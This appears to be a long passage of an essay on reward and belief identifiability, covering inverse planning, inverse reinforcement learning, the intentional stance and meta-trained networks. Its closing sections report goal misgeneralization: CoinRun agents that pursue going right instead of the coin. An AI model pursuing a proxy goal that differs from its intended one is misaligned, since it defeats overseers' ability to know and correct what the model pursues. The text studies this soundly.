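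The other reply is that perhaps we should call people rational if they make the best use of their limited time, memory and attention. Relying too heavily on the octopus's tentacles could then be reasonable, since keeping track of two priors is hard work. But this adds effort to the cost function, and nobody has measured that effort. Almost any mistake becomes optimal if avoiding it would have taken enough effort, so this is the same degeneracy that Acerbi, Ma and Vijayakumar described, with one more term to adjust.

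Manipulating effort independently would help test whether limited resources are the explanation, and Lin and colleagues tried this. They expected people who had to learn about both throwers at once to transfer less than people who learned about them one at a time. The first group did score lower, 0.46 against 0.59, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. For now, limited resources remain a reasonable hypothesis with little support from this task.

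Levy's conclusion seems correct, but it doesn't answer the mechanistic question. The people in the timing experiment could have a separate prior and cost and still fall short of Bayes' standard, because they combine the two imperfectly or learn them at different speeds. Eve has no beliefs about the striker, yet she meets the standard on every shot as long as the fines stay the same.

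## Inferring what an agent wants from what it does

In the timing and reaching experiments, the researchers knew what they were rewarding. Most observers know less. Someone who sees a woman stop in the street, turn and run back the other way can only guess whether she forgot something, changed her mind or had just finished an errand. Psychologists and computer scientists have turned this kind of guessing into a Bayesian calculation. Here "Bayesian" describes the observer's reasoning, and the conclusions about the woman depend heavily on what the observer first assumed about her.

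### Planning in reverse

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, assume that an agent plans fairly well, given what it believes. An observer can then work out how likely the agent's actions would be under each possible goal, and apply Bayes' rule:

P(goal | actions, surroundings) ∝ P(actions | goal, surroundings) × P(goal | surroundings)

The likelihood comes from a model of planning. Each action has a value, here minus the cost of reaching the goal that way, and the agent picks an action with probability proportional to exp(β × value). The agent nearly always takes the best route when β is large and chooses almost at random when β is near zero.

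Suppose Fay is going to either the bank or the bakery, and the observer considers both equally likely. A wall with a gap in it stands in her way. The bank is 11 steps away whether she goes round the wall or through the gap. The bakery is 10 steps away through the gap and 12 round the wall. Fay goes round. With β = 1, someone heading for the bakery would go round only 12% of the time, and someone heading for the bank would do so 50% of the time. The probability that she is going to the bank rises to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.12), or about 0.81.

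This calculation doesn't make Fay a Bayesian. In the version Baker and colleagues tested, the agent already knows the whole layout, so it has nothing to infer.

An experiment tested whether people make these inferences about others. Sixteen volunteers watched dots, introduced as intelligent aliens, move through small mazes with three marked goals. Whenever the animation paused, they rated how likely each goal was. The best planning model allowed for occasional changes of goal, and its probabilities correlated with people's ratings at 0.97. But a much cruder rule, that the alien is probably heading for whatever it last moved towards, reached 0.96. The two differed mainly on a few trials in which the alien had walked round a wall instead of through a gap in it, and its latest steps fitted two goals equally well. People took the detour into account and rated one goal nearly twice as likely as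 the other. The planning model gave similar results, but under the crude rule the two goals were about equally likely.

A second group of 16 saw a longer path and then judged what the alien's goal had been at an earlier point. The correlations were 0.95 for the planning model and 0.91 for the crude rule. This is decent evidence for the behavioural reading of "Bayesian" as a description of the people judging, but not of the aliens, which were dots following a script.

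The fits also show a trade-off between random movement and changes of goal as explanations for an alien's detours. When Baker and colleagues allowed each alien only one fixed goal, the first experiment's ratings fitted best with β = 0.5. When they allowed the goal to change, the best fit was β = 2, which implies less random movement, because changes of goal could account for some of the detours.

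What an observer can infer from Fay's walk depends heavily on β. If β is 0.1, the walk barely changes the probability that she is going to the bank, raising it to 0.53. If β is −1, which describes someone who prefers longer routes, the same walk lowers the probability to 0.36. So the observer has to know something about how well Fay plans before treating her route as evidence of where she wants to go.

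### One choice, three explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what happens when the observer doesn't know this. They split an agent into a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, and a *planner*, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all the agent's biases and mistakes. An explanation of an agent's behaviour is a planner and a reward function that together produce it.

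Fay now stands at a machine with two buttons, tea and coffee, and always presses tea. At least three explanations fit perfectly:

| Planner | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | Fay presses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: picks the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Tea |
| Anti-rational: picks the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Tea |
| Fixed: picks tea whatever the reward | 0 | 0 | Tea |

A friend who wants to please Fay should bring her tea if the first explanation is right and coffee if the second is right. If the third is right, the choice of drink makes no difference.

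More data can rule out some explanations of an agent's behaviour, but not all of them. Suppose Fay switches to coffee when tea costs five dollars more. The natural explanation is that she likes tea and also likes money. But an anti-rational Fay, who always does what she wants least, would also switch if she hated tea and loved losing money, because the option with the lowest value of −R is also the option with the highest value of R. Reversing both the planner and the reward leaves behaviour unchanged in every possible situation, whatever the planner and reward are. So although changing the coaches' fines could distinguish Cleo from Dan, it could not distinguish Cleo from an anti-rational goalkeeper who loves paying fines.

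Any reward function fits any behaviour if the observer can choose the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann connect this to David Hume's point that nobody can derive an "ought" from an "is" without further assumptions.

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that we can't rule out the anti-rational Fay by preferring simpler explanations, at least when simplicity means the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Running an explanation's planner on its reward produces the behaviour, so no explanation that fits can be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour. A few extra lines can turn that program into an explanation. One way is to write a planner that ignores the reward and runs the program. Another is to give a reward of 1 to whatever the program would do and 0 to everything else, and add a planner that picks the action with the largest immediate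 reward. Both are about as short as an explanation can be. Reversing an explanation adds only two minus signs, so it makes the explanation barely longer.

In the two-button example, the sensible explanation is also short. For real people, it is probably much longer than the degenerate ones, because it would have to include details such as how much irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay, and why the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this at some length but present it as a conjecture, not a theorem. The problem of the minus signs exists whether or not the conjecture is true.

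Program length also depends on the programming language, and somebody could design a language in which the sensible explanation is a single character. But designing that language requires already knowing the sensible explanation, so this is little help in finding it. Penalising slow programs as well as long ones doesn't solve the problem either.

A blog post, *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, compares explanations that predict the same behaviour to two physical theories with identical predictions. No data will ever change the theories' relative probability, but it doesn't matter which one we use. It does matter which preferences we attribute to Fay, because her friend has to decide which drink to bring. The explanations also predict different behaviour if Fay's planner changes while her reward stays the same. For example, if the anti-rational Fay became rational, she would start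 pressing coffee.

### What rational agents still leave open

Assuming that the agent is rational rules out the negated reward but still doesn't identify the true one. Computer scientists call recovering a reward from behaviour *inverse reinforcement learning*. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) catalogues how much ambiguity about the reward each kind of data leaves.

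The best-known ambiguity is *potential shaping*, which Andrew Ng and colleagues introduced in 1999. Let R(s, a, s′) be the reward for taking action a in state s and ending up in state s′. Let γ be the discount factor, so that a reward one step later counts for γ times as much. Now assign any number Φ(s) to each state, with zero for states where the task ends, and define a new reward:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

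An agent that maximises its total discounted reward will make the same choices under R′ as under R. For example, let γ be 0.9, and let Φ be 10 for a park on Fay's way to work and 0 everywhere else. Under R′, Fay gains an extra 9 points when she enters the park, loses 1 for every further step she spends there, and loses 10 when she leaves. If she leaves on the next step, the loss of 10 is discounted to 9 at the time she enters, so it cancels the gain. If she stays forever, the discounted losses also add up to 9. Fay would therefore take the same route to work if she loved arriving in parks but hated being in them and leaving them as she would if she didn't care about parks. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains this in terms of the total reward along a path. Shaping and positive rescaling together amount to shifting and stretching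 that total, like converting Celsius to Fahrenheit.

This is often harmless, as Skalse and colleagues point out, because someone who wants to know only which action is best doesn't need to know which version of the reward is right. A different ambiguity makes it much harder to predict behaviour in a new environment. Suppose that pressing a button turns on a red or a green light with equal probability, and that Fay's behaviour implies that pressing it is worth 1 point on average. Each light might be worth 1 point, or red might be worth 100 and green −98. If someone rewires the button so that it always turns on the green light, Fay should keep pressing it in the first case and avoid it in the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that when rewards can depend on outcomes in this way, a learned reward may be essentially unconstrained wherever the new environment works differently from the old one.

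Mistakes can help the observer. If Fay always presses tea, we learn only that she prefers it. If she presses tea 88% of the time and follows the exponential rule with β = 1, tea must be worth about 2 points more than coffee. But this inference relies on knowing β. If β is 2, tea is worth only about 1 point more, and if β is −1, coffee is worth about 2 points more.

### More environments, more assumptions, more evidence

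The most natural remedy is to watch the same agent in varied conditions. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows that for agents who randomise in a particular way, an observer can recover the reward up to a constant from behaviour under two different discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments. The park example shows why this can work. If γ drops to 0.5, the penalty of 10 for leaving counts for only 5 when Fay enters, so the Fay with strong feelings about parks gains 4 points from a visit and will now make a detour for one, while the Fay who doesn't care about parks won't.

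Observing an agent in two environments isn't always enough to identify its reward. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that a false reward fits the agent's behavior in both environments if one shaping in the first and another in the second turn the true reward into that same false one. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a condition that an analyst can check in advance to find out whether this will happen.

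The observer also has to know how much each agent discounts the future. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) points out that with the wrong discount factors, the rewards that fit the data may not include the true one. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that even perfect data on behaviour in a single fixed environment identifies the reward only up to shaping and up to changes in whatever the agent never encounters. Those unidentified rewards matter to anyone predicting the agent's behaviour in new situations.

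None of this helps with the minus signs, which remain in every environment. Removing them requires an assumption about the planner. Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021) accept this in *Inverse Decision Modeling* and make the assumptions explicit. The analyst fixes some features of the decision-maker and infers the others from behaviour. For example, an analyst could fix what a group of doctors is trying to achieve, then estimate how biased their beliefs are or how flexibly they act. This seems like the right practical response, but in this example the analyst has assumed the goal. A good fit would be evidence about the doctors' biases given that goal, and only weak evidence that they have it.

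Another option is to examine how the agent works internally. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She holds a full house, which only an unlikely hand could beat, and she stays in even though Bob is betting very confidently. Perhaps she wants money and has worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or perhaps she wants to flatter Bob by losing to him, and has concluded from his betting that she will lose. As in Ben's case, a different belief combined with the opposite wish produces the same choice. If Alice were a computer program, we could check whether she estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, and whether she stays in when the estimate is high or when it is low.

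That works only if the variable labelled "cards" tracks the cards. A good way to check is to change the variable and watch the output, as Tsvilodub and colleagues did with their flight recommenders. Even then, some of the ambiguity is in how we describe the program. An engineer could describe a program that stores −R and picks the lowest value as a sensible program for minimising penalties. Internal evidence can identify the quantity that controls the choice, but we still have to assume that agents mostly try to get what they want before we can call that quantity something the agent wants rather than something it dreads.

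### When good behaviour counts as Bayesian

Good performance may itself be evidence that a system is Bayesian. A theorem that the statistician Abraham Wald proved in the 1940s seems to support this. It concerns rules for turning observations into actions, which can be compared by their average loss in each possible state of the world. One rule *dominates* another if its average loss is no higher in any state and lower in at least one, so it would be odd to use the dominated rule.

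In its simplest form, Wald's *complete class theorem* assumes that the world has finitely many possible states, that the loss function and the probability of each observation in each state are given, and that the decision-maker may choose between rules at random. Then every undominated rule is Bayesian, meaning that it minimises expected loss for some prior. If the set of achievable average losses is also closed and bounded below, every non-Bayesian rule is dominated by a Bayesian one.

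With infinitely many states, the theorem needs further conditions, usually involving compactness and continuity. Without them, an undominated rule might be only a limit of Bayesian rules. For example, using the sample average to estimate the centre of a bell curve is undominated under squared error, but no prior whose probabilities sum to one would produce it.

Eve, the goalkeeper without beliefs, lets in 10% of shots to the left and 40% of shots to the right. Suppose that letting in one percentage point fewer on the left would mean letting in four more on the right. Her rule is then the best one both for Cleo, with her 4:1 prior, and for Dan, with his 4:1 fines. So a Bayesian description of Eve always exists, but its prior depends on the loss function we supply. The theorem takes the loss function as given, so it can't be used to discover what Eve wants.

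A poor rule can also be undominated. For example, a keeper might always dive left, whatever his glimpse of the run-up suggests. He saves every shot on the left. As long as any glimpse could precede a left shot, every other rule lets in some of those shots. So no rule dominates his, and it is Bayesian for someone certain that every shot goes left. The theorem does exclude a keeper who ignores an informative glimpse and tosses a coin, because following the glimpse would save more shots on both sides. But calling undominated behaviour "Bayesian" mostly means that it doesn't waste information under *some* prior, which may be implausible.

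### The intentional stance

In Daniel Dennett's terms, we take the *intentional stance* when we predict what a system will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and the *physical stance* when we predict its behaviour from the laws that govern its parts. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, summarise his proposal as saying that we should treat a system as an agent if doing so predicts its behaviour better than the physical stance does.

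In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) ask the more permissive question of which beliefs and goals we could attribute to a system without contradiction. They describe the system only by how its outputs depend on its past inputs. An attribution is an imaginary environment that receives the system's actions, sends back sensations and sometimes produces a hidden signal meaning "success". The attribution is permissible if no other behaviour would be more likely to produce at least one success in that environment.

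The imaginary environment represents what the system supposedly believes about the world and wants from it. McGregor and colleagues call this combination a *normative-epistemic state*, and they don't think the two parts can easily be separated. This fits the earlier results, in which behaviour constrained only the product of a prior and a loss, or the combination of a planner and a reward.

Every system provably has a permissible attribution. Dennett's lectern, for instance, behaves optimally in an environment where it succeeds by staying put and can never succeed once it has moved. The same construction works for any *deterministic* system, meaning one that always responds to the same history in the same way, and makes its actual behaviour the only optimal one. A system that acts at random can't be uniquely optimal, because each of the fixed behaviours it randomises between would do just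 as well. But it still has a trivial attribution, such as one with an environment where success doesn't depend on its actions.

Updating in this framework can differ from ordinary Bayesian updating. Suppose a stranded hiker needs to get one distress call through. Her first call has a 90% chance of reaching the rescuers. If it does, they switch to channel A, and if it doesn't, they keep listening on channel B. She gets no reply either way. An ordinary Bayesian would now assign a probability of 0.9 to the rescuers being on channel A. But the hiker should make her second call on channel B, as though she were certain they were there, because if they are on A, they have already heard her.

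McGregor and colleagues call the rule behind this *value-laden filtering*. The attributed beliefs change by Bayes' rule, given both what the system has observed and the assumption that it hasn't yet succeeded, even if it has. The researchers prove that if an attribution is permissible now, the updated version will be permissible at the next step. An observer can also rewrite the attribution so that later successes don't count, and then ordinary Bayesian updating works too. Whether the hiker's "beliefs" follow the usual rule therefore depends on how the observer chooses to describe her goal.

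The result has limits. For example, value-laden filtering doesn't describe how the beliefs attributed to the absent-minded driver change. In this well-known puzzle, a driver can't remember whether he has already passed his first exit, and his best strategy is to turn off at random.

The companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025), draws a sceptical conclusion from the theorem about deterministic systems. If every such system is uniquely optimal for something, it is hard to see how behaviour could distinguish agents from everything else. This is a good objection to any test that accepts whatever goal fits. It is less of a problem for a test that specifies beforehand which goals count and how probable each is, because few researchers would include a goal such as "do exactly what this lectern does".

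### Beliefs in the system's states

A stricter approach uses the system's internal states. Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, consider a machine whose internal state changes with each input. An interpretation consists of a model of how the hidden part of the world produces the inputs and a belief assigned to each internal state. It is consistent if, whenever an input changes the machine's state, the belief assigned to the new state is what Bayes' rule requires, given the old state's belief and the input.

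A machine that counts heads and tails passes if we interpret a state with h heads and t tails as the belief Beta(1 + h, 1 + t) about the coin's bias. A simpler machine that stores only the difference between the two counts also passes, as long as its model allows just two suitable biases, such as 0.75 and 0.25. If these are equally likely at first, each head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.75 by three and each tail divides them by three, so the odds depend only on the difference.

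Many machines fail this test because Bayes' rule allows only one posterior after a given input, so every state the machine might move to must have the same belief. If a machine with finitely many states can move from any state to any other on any input, all its states must have the same belief, and its only interpretation is a trivial one in which it has nothing to learn about. The test is therefore more demanding than that of McGregor and colleagues, who ignore internal states.

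The test may be too demanding because it covers only exact updating. A brain that tracks evidence very well could fail it over a little noise in the wrong place.

It is also too lenient in another way. We can interpret the first machine as we did the second, because we can calculate the difference from its two counts. Suppose it has counted 1,002 heads and 1,000 tails. On one interpretation, it believes that the coin is almost exactly fair, and its forecast for heads is 0.50. On the other, it is 90% confident that the coin has a bias of 0.75, and its forecast is 0.70. Both interpretations are consistent, and we can't choose between them by examining how the counters work. If the machine also placed bets, those would be evidence, but Ben's bets show that we would also need to know something about the payoffs.

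Biehl and Virgo extend the test to machines that act. The interpretation now includes a reward, and the machine must always take the action that is best given the belief assigned to its current state. This ties the beliefs to what the machine physically does. The reward is less constrained, because a shaped version of it would make the same actions optimal and so would also pass the test.

### Attributions that could turn out wrong

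McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework can't identify which of the permissible attributions are better. Dennett's criterion of prediction is more helpful. Nobody can write down the lectern's supposed goal, or a reward of 1 for whatever Fay does, without already knowing the behaviour, so neither attribution can predict anything beyond what has already happened.

The ordinary hypothesis, by contrast, is that Fay likes tea and presses buttons sensibly. It predicts that if an observer swaps the two buttons after watching her for five days, she will press the tea button in its new position. If she only has a habit of pressing the left button, she will keep pressing that one. Baker and colleagues describe infants who seem to reason similarly. After seeing someone take an efficient route to a goal, the infants expect that person to take whatever route is most efficient when the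 surroundings change.

To learn much from attributing a goal to a trained system, the analyst should therefore choose the allowed goals and the planner in advance, fit them to some of the behaviour, and test them on cases where the goal and a simpler rule predict different behaviour. Such cases may be rare, as the unnecessary detours were in the maze experiment, and a high average score on ordinary cases is weak evidence for the goal.

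The button test still can't rule out the possibility that Fay hates tea and reliably gets what she hates. An observer who only wants to predict which button she will press can ignore this possibility. Someone who plans to help her, or to make her better at getting what she wants, has to assume it is false or find independent evidence about how she makes decisions.

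## Small networks trained on prediction and gambling tasks

Someone studying what a trained network believes or wants has an advantage over someone watching Fay, because the network's builders know which tasks it practised and how they scored it. For some kinds of training, this is enough to work out in advance what the network should end up doing. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) does this for *memory-based meta-learning*, in which a recurrent network practises on many short tasks from one family, such as coins with different biases. A recurrent network reads its inputs one at a time and carries a memory state from each step to the next. After practice, its weights stay fixed, so it can adapt to each new task only through its memory.

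### Why log loss favours the posterior predictive distribution

Suppose each training game starts by drawing a coin's bias θ uniformly between 0 and 1. The network never sees θ. Before each toss it gives a probability for heads, and after the toss it is scored by *log loss*, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. A forecast of 0.9 for heads gives a loss of 0.11 if the coin lands heads and 2.30 if it lands tails.

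Now take a million of these games and keep only those that open with a head, about 500,000. Coins that favour heads are overrepresented among them, so about 333,000 of these games, or two-thirds, continue with a second head. The network has seen the same thing in all of them, so it must give the same forecast q in all of them. Its average loss on the second toss is

−(2/3) log q − (1/3) log(1 − q)

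This is lowest when q is 2/3, which is also what the Bayesian formula (1 + heads)/(2 + tosses) gives after one head in one toss. Bayes' rule didn't have to be programmed into the network, because keeping only the games that open with a head has the same effect as applying the rule. Each coin's games remain in proportion to its chance of landing heads.

The general argument is similar. Let τ be a whole sequence of observations, and let π(τ) be the probability that the network gives it, found by multiplying its step-by-step forecasts. The average loss over all tasks and sequences is

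Σθ P(θ) Στ P(τ | θ) × [−log π(τ)]

The part in brackets doesn't depend on θ, so we can add up over the tasks first:

−Στ P(τ) log π(τ), where P(τ) = Σθ P(θ) P(τ | θ)

This equals the entropy of P, which the network can't change, plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between P and π, which is zero only when the two are identical. So the best possible network gives every sequence its probability under the mixture of all the tasks. Its forecast for the next observation is then

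P(next | past) = Σθ P(θ | past) × P(next | θ, past)

This is the posterior predictive distribution, with the frequencies of the training tasks as the prior.

The result depends on the loss. If the loss were instead the absolute difference between the network's forecast and the outcome (1 for heads, 0 for tails), the best forecast after one head would be 1. Ortega and colleagues describe the choice of loss as specifying what it means to solve the task.

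We can use the normative reading of "Bayesian" to make a prediction about these networks, though we can't predict anything about a particular system from that reading alone. The prediction holds only if the network has enough memory to track whatever matters about the past, starts every game in the same memory state, and practises on enough sampled games. Training must also find the minimum, which Ortega and colleagues call "a very strong assumption".

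The argument also applies only to the training distribution. Outside it, a network that learned the uniform prior perfectly should sometimes make predictable errors. After three heads in a row, it should give heads a probability of 0.8, even if every coin it is now tested on lands heads 99% of the time.

### Why reward favours the Bayes-optimal policy

In gambling tasks, a player's choices affect what she learns. The *Bayes-optimal policy* is the way of playing that earns the most on average, given the prior. It takes into account what the player might learn from each choice.

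Suppose Gina has two plays left and a choice of two slot machines. She knows that machine A pays a dollar 52% of the time. Machine B's chance of paying a dollar could be anything from 0 to 1, with a uniform prior. If she plays A twice, she earns $1.04 on average. If she plays B first, she earns 50 cents on average from that play. If B pays, her forecast for it rises to 2/3 and she should stay with it, and if it doesn't, her forecast falls to 1/3 and she should go back to A. Her average total is

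0.50 + ½ × 0.667 + ½ × 0.52 ≈ $1.09

So she should start with B, even though A would be the better bet if she had only one play.

Training on reward pushes a network towards this policy for much the same reason that log loss pushes it towards the Bayesian forecast. Among training games with the same history so far, the machines pay off at the frequencies the posterior predicts. To maximise its average reward, the network must therefore respond to each history as a Bayesian would with the training frequencies as her prior.

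One difference is that the network has to generate its own experience, so it can't learn from good play until it plays well. The training scheme in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* therefore starts with random play. The network chooses actions by the same exponential rule used to describe Fay's walk, with β rising from zero as its estimates of each action's value improve.

Scoring the network differently on the same tasks can produce a different strategy. Suppose we train it with log loss to predict the moves of an expert who knows how often B pays. The expert plays B whenever B's chance of paying is above 52%, which happens in 48% of games. The network therefore learns to start with B 48% of the time, whether it has one play left or two. This strategy, *Thompson sampling*, uses the same posterior as the Bayes-optimal policy but doesn't weigh the information gained from a play against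 the expected winnings given up to get it.

### Do trained networks behave this way?

*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) tested the theory on 14 tasks whose solutions can be calculated. In ten, the network predicted the next observation from a coin, a three-way draw, or a normal or exponential distribution. The other four were *two-armed bandits*, in which the network repeatedly chose between two slot machines with unknown payouts. Each episode lasted 20 steps.

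The networks were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), a common kind of recurrent network. Those for prediction had layers 32 units wide and trained for 10 million steps, while those for bandits had layers 256 units wide and trained for 100 million. For each task, the researchers trained ten networks from different random starting weights and compared each with the Bayesian solution on 500 episodes.

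For prediction, they summed the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two forecasts over the 20 steps. For bandits, they compared total reward instead, because a task can have several optimal policies, which would make a similar comparison unfair. For example, if a player knows nothing about either of two machines, it makes no difference which she tries first.

Working out the Bayes-optimal policy by considering every possible sequence of wins and losses takes too long in all but short games, so the researchers used the *Gittins index*, which scores each machine from its own record alone. A machine's score is the payout rate that a second machine, whose rate is known and fixed, would need for a player to find the two equally attractive. With two plays left, Gina's machine B scores 5/9, so it is as attractive as a machine that she knows pays 56% of the time. The player always chooses the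 machine with the higher score. The theorem that proves this policy optimal assumes a game that never ends, in which rewards count for less the later they arrive, so the benchmark is an approximation for 20-step games.

The trained networks were virtually indistinguishable from the Bayesian solutions in both kinds of task. They differed from each other early in training, but all converged on very similar behaviour. They still performed well when the researchers extended the episodes to 30 steps.

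Memory mattered, as the theory predicts. The researchers also trained networks without a memory state, which received only a fixed number of recent steps as input. These networks did much worse than the ones with memory when the input covered only a few steps. When it covered the whole episode, they did almost as well on some tasks but not on others.

This is better evidence for the behavioural reading than most experiments on people provide. Psychologists usually have to estimate a person's prior from the same responses they want to explain. Here the researchers set the prior when they chose the training tasks, so they couldn't adjust it afterwards to improve the fit.

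However, the test episodes came from the tasks the networks had trained on, and the measure used for bandits ignores differences in behavior that don't reduce reward. The benchmark also depends on the reward, since a Gittins index measures how much a machine is worth to someone who wants its payouts. Matching the benchmark therefore shows that a network is good at earning the reward it was trained on, in the tasks it was trained on. It is weak evidence about what the network would pursue if payouts no longer coincided with something else it could have learned to seek.

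### Comparing the machines inside

Mikulik and colleagues also looked for the Bayesian calculation inside the networks. A network with fixed weights is a *state machine*, in which the current state and the next input determine the output and the new state. The Bayesian solution is also a state machine. For coin tosses, it is the counter of heads and tails from the previous section.

One machine *simulates* another if we can translate every state of the second machine into a state of the first so that matching states give the same outputs and still match after each new input. If each can simulate the other, the researchers consider them computationally equivalent.

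Suppose a machine writes down every toss in order. We can translate its list into counts, so the Bayesian machine, which keeps only the counts, can simulate it. We can't translate the counts back into a list, because one head and one tail could be either "heads, tails" or "tails, heads". Over 20 tosses, the counting machine needs 231 states, while the list-keeping machine needs more than two million.

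Real networks have continuous states, so Mikulik and colleagues tested for approximate simulation. Each network's memory held 64 numbers for prediction tasks and 512 for gambling tasks, and they reduced it to the two to four directions along which it varied most. They then trained a small neural network to translate between this reduced memory and the Bayesian state, and measured the errors in both the translated states and the resulting outputs.

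Translating the network's states into Bayesian ones produced almost negligible errors, but translating in the other direction sometimes produced considerably different outputs. The researchers suspect that the networks store unnecessary detail, such as the order of the tosses, because training doesn't reward them for discarding it.

The state errors were often no lower for trained networks than for untrained ones, especially in the bandit tasks. Mikulik and colleagues attribute this to a *reservoir effect*, in which a large network with random weights tends to send every history to a different state. Such a network works much like the list-keeping machine, so a good translator can recover the counts from it. Being able to read the right statistics out of a network therefore isn't evidence that training put them there. The output errors are better evidence, because an untrained network doesn't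 produce Bayesian forecasts.

The reverse translation comes closest here to an intervention, since it puts a state derived from the Bayesian machine into the network and checks what the network does. Its partial failure is only weak evidence against the mechanistic reading, because the researchers built these states by setting all the other directions in the network's memory to their average values, which may itself have disrupted the outputs. The networks clearly keep the information a Bayesian needs and use it well, but it's less clear that they organise it as a Bayesian posterior.

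### When reward doesn't teach a belief state

More recent work suggests that reward alone is often a poor way to teach a network a compact *belief state*, a probability distribution over the hidden state of what it observes. *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (Kuo, Dabney and colleagues, 2025) applied the simulation test to six kinds of task. It compared networks trained only on reward with networks made of two parts. The first part learned to predict the next observation and reward from a compressed summary of the past, and the second chose actions using only that summary. Training to earn reward changed only the second part.

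The bottleneck states of networks with a predictive part matched Bayesian beliefs more closely than those of networks without one, in both directions of the simulation test, even on tasks where both kinds of network played optimally. So optimal play isn't good evidence that a network has a compact belief state. The networks with a predictive part also generalised better.

The difference affected performance when the network had to search for information. In one task, one of ten machines, the target, paid 5 points and the others paid 1. An eleventh machine paid at most 1 point, but its payout revealed the target. For instance, a payout of 0.3 meant the third machine. A player should use the eleventh machine once and then stick with the target. On tasks that required this kind of search, only the networks with a predictive part learned both good representations and good policies. But even a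 perfect belief state wouldn't determine a network's choices, because it leaves out the payoffs, as Ada and Ben's shared posterior did.

*When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) trained agents to steer a hidden machine towards a target state, and measured both their reward and how well their networks encoded the machine's true state. How reward related to encoding depended on how strong the training was, whether the machine ever merged different states into one, and how much the observations revealed. Training on prediction recovered the hidden state only as the observations became informative. The past fully determined the machine's state, so the experiment didn't test belief under uncertainty, but it gives another reason to measure reward and representation separately.

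### Training other attitudes to risk

The Bayes-optimal policy maximises average reward, so it is indifferent between a guaranteed zero and an even chance of winning or losing a point. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues, 2022) changed the training so that networks would learn other attitudes to risk.

Their networks chose between two urns and drew a marble from the chosen one, with green worth 1 point, white 0 and red −1. During training, the odds of each outcome depended on how much the network itself valued that outcome:

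tilted probability ∝ true probability × exp(β × value)

With β = −1, the draws are biased against the network. An urn with five red and five green marbles would produce red 88% of the time, so it would be worth −0.76 on average. When β is close to zero, an urn's value is roughly its true average payoff plus β times the variance of the payoff.

The researchers then tested five networks for each setting, using fair draws and all 66 possible mixes of ten marbles. Networks trained with β = −1 mostly chose an urn with only white marbles over the risky one, and those trained with higher β chose the risky urn more often. Networks trained with β = 0 were nearly indifferent to risk.

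This is the identifiability problem again. We could describe a cautious network as expecting fair draws and disliking variation, or as expecting unfavorable draws and wanting as many points as possible. The second description fits its training better, but both predict similar choices between urns.

Grau-Moya and colleagues also trained networks to respond to *ambiguity*, which they distinguish from risk because the odds are unknown. They first trained 20 networks on the three familiar colours. The networks' estimates tended to be similar for familiar marbles but different for new ones. The researchers then added blue marbles to the urns and trained another network to choose using the 20 networks' estimates. When later given yellow marbles, which were new to all the networks, it avoided them if blue marbles had lost it points and sought them out if blue marbles had earned it points.

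A standard Bayesian would treat the yellow marbles as one more gamble and average over their possible values. These networks had instead learned a general attitude to the unfamiliar from a single example. So a network's Bayes-optimality results from a particular training protocol with fixed odds and average reward, and changing the protocol can produce behavior that is not Bayes-optimal.

### Two objectives with the same optimal policy

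Even under the standard protocol, training can fail to determine the network's goal. Suppose that in every training game a green lamp lights up exactly when a slot machine pays out. Collecting dollars and collecting flashes of the lamp then have the same Gittins indices and the same optimal policy, so a network that matches the benchmark perfectly could be pursuing either, or neither. We would find out only by testing it on games where the lamp lights up on losing plays.

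The game-playing agents from the first section are a real example of this. In their game, CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In the training levels for *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, so "get the coin" and "go right" required the same behaviour. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents generally still went to the end of the level. These agents had no memory and weren't meta-trained, so they don't directly test the theory of Ortega and colleagues. But the ambiguity comes from the reward and the training levels, and memory wouldn't remove it.

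It's easy to overestimate how strongly such an agent pursues the coin. In *CoinRun* (2023), a similarly trained agent got the randomly placed coin in 59% of levels, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava.

In the original experiments, the researchers also tried to work out more precisely what their agent was pursuing. Its network had two outputs, an *actor* that chose moves and a *critic* that estimated future reward. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall at the end of the level and did not discernibly depend on whether a coin was visible. But when the researchers let the agent pass through the wall, it went through and kept moving right in all 114 cases. The critic's estimates therefore suggested that the agent's goal was to reach the wall, while its behaviour suggested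 that the goal was to go right.

*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh and Nguyen, 2024) tested CoinRun agents that could ask a supervisor for help. Agents that used their internal state to decide when to ask did so only after they had already made mistakes. Further investigation suggested that this internal state didn't represent the coin. If so, the agents can't have represented the coin as a goal, and they couldn't have noticed that it had moved.

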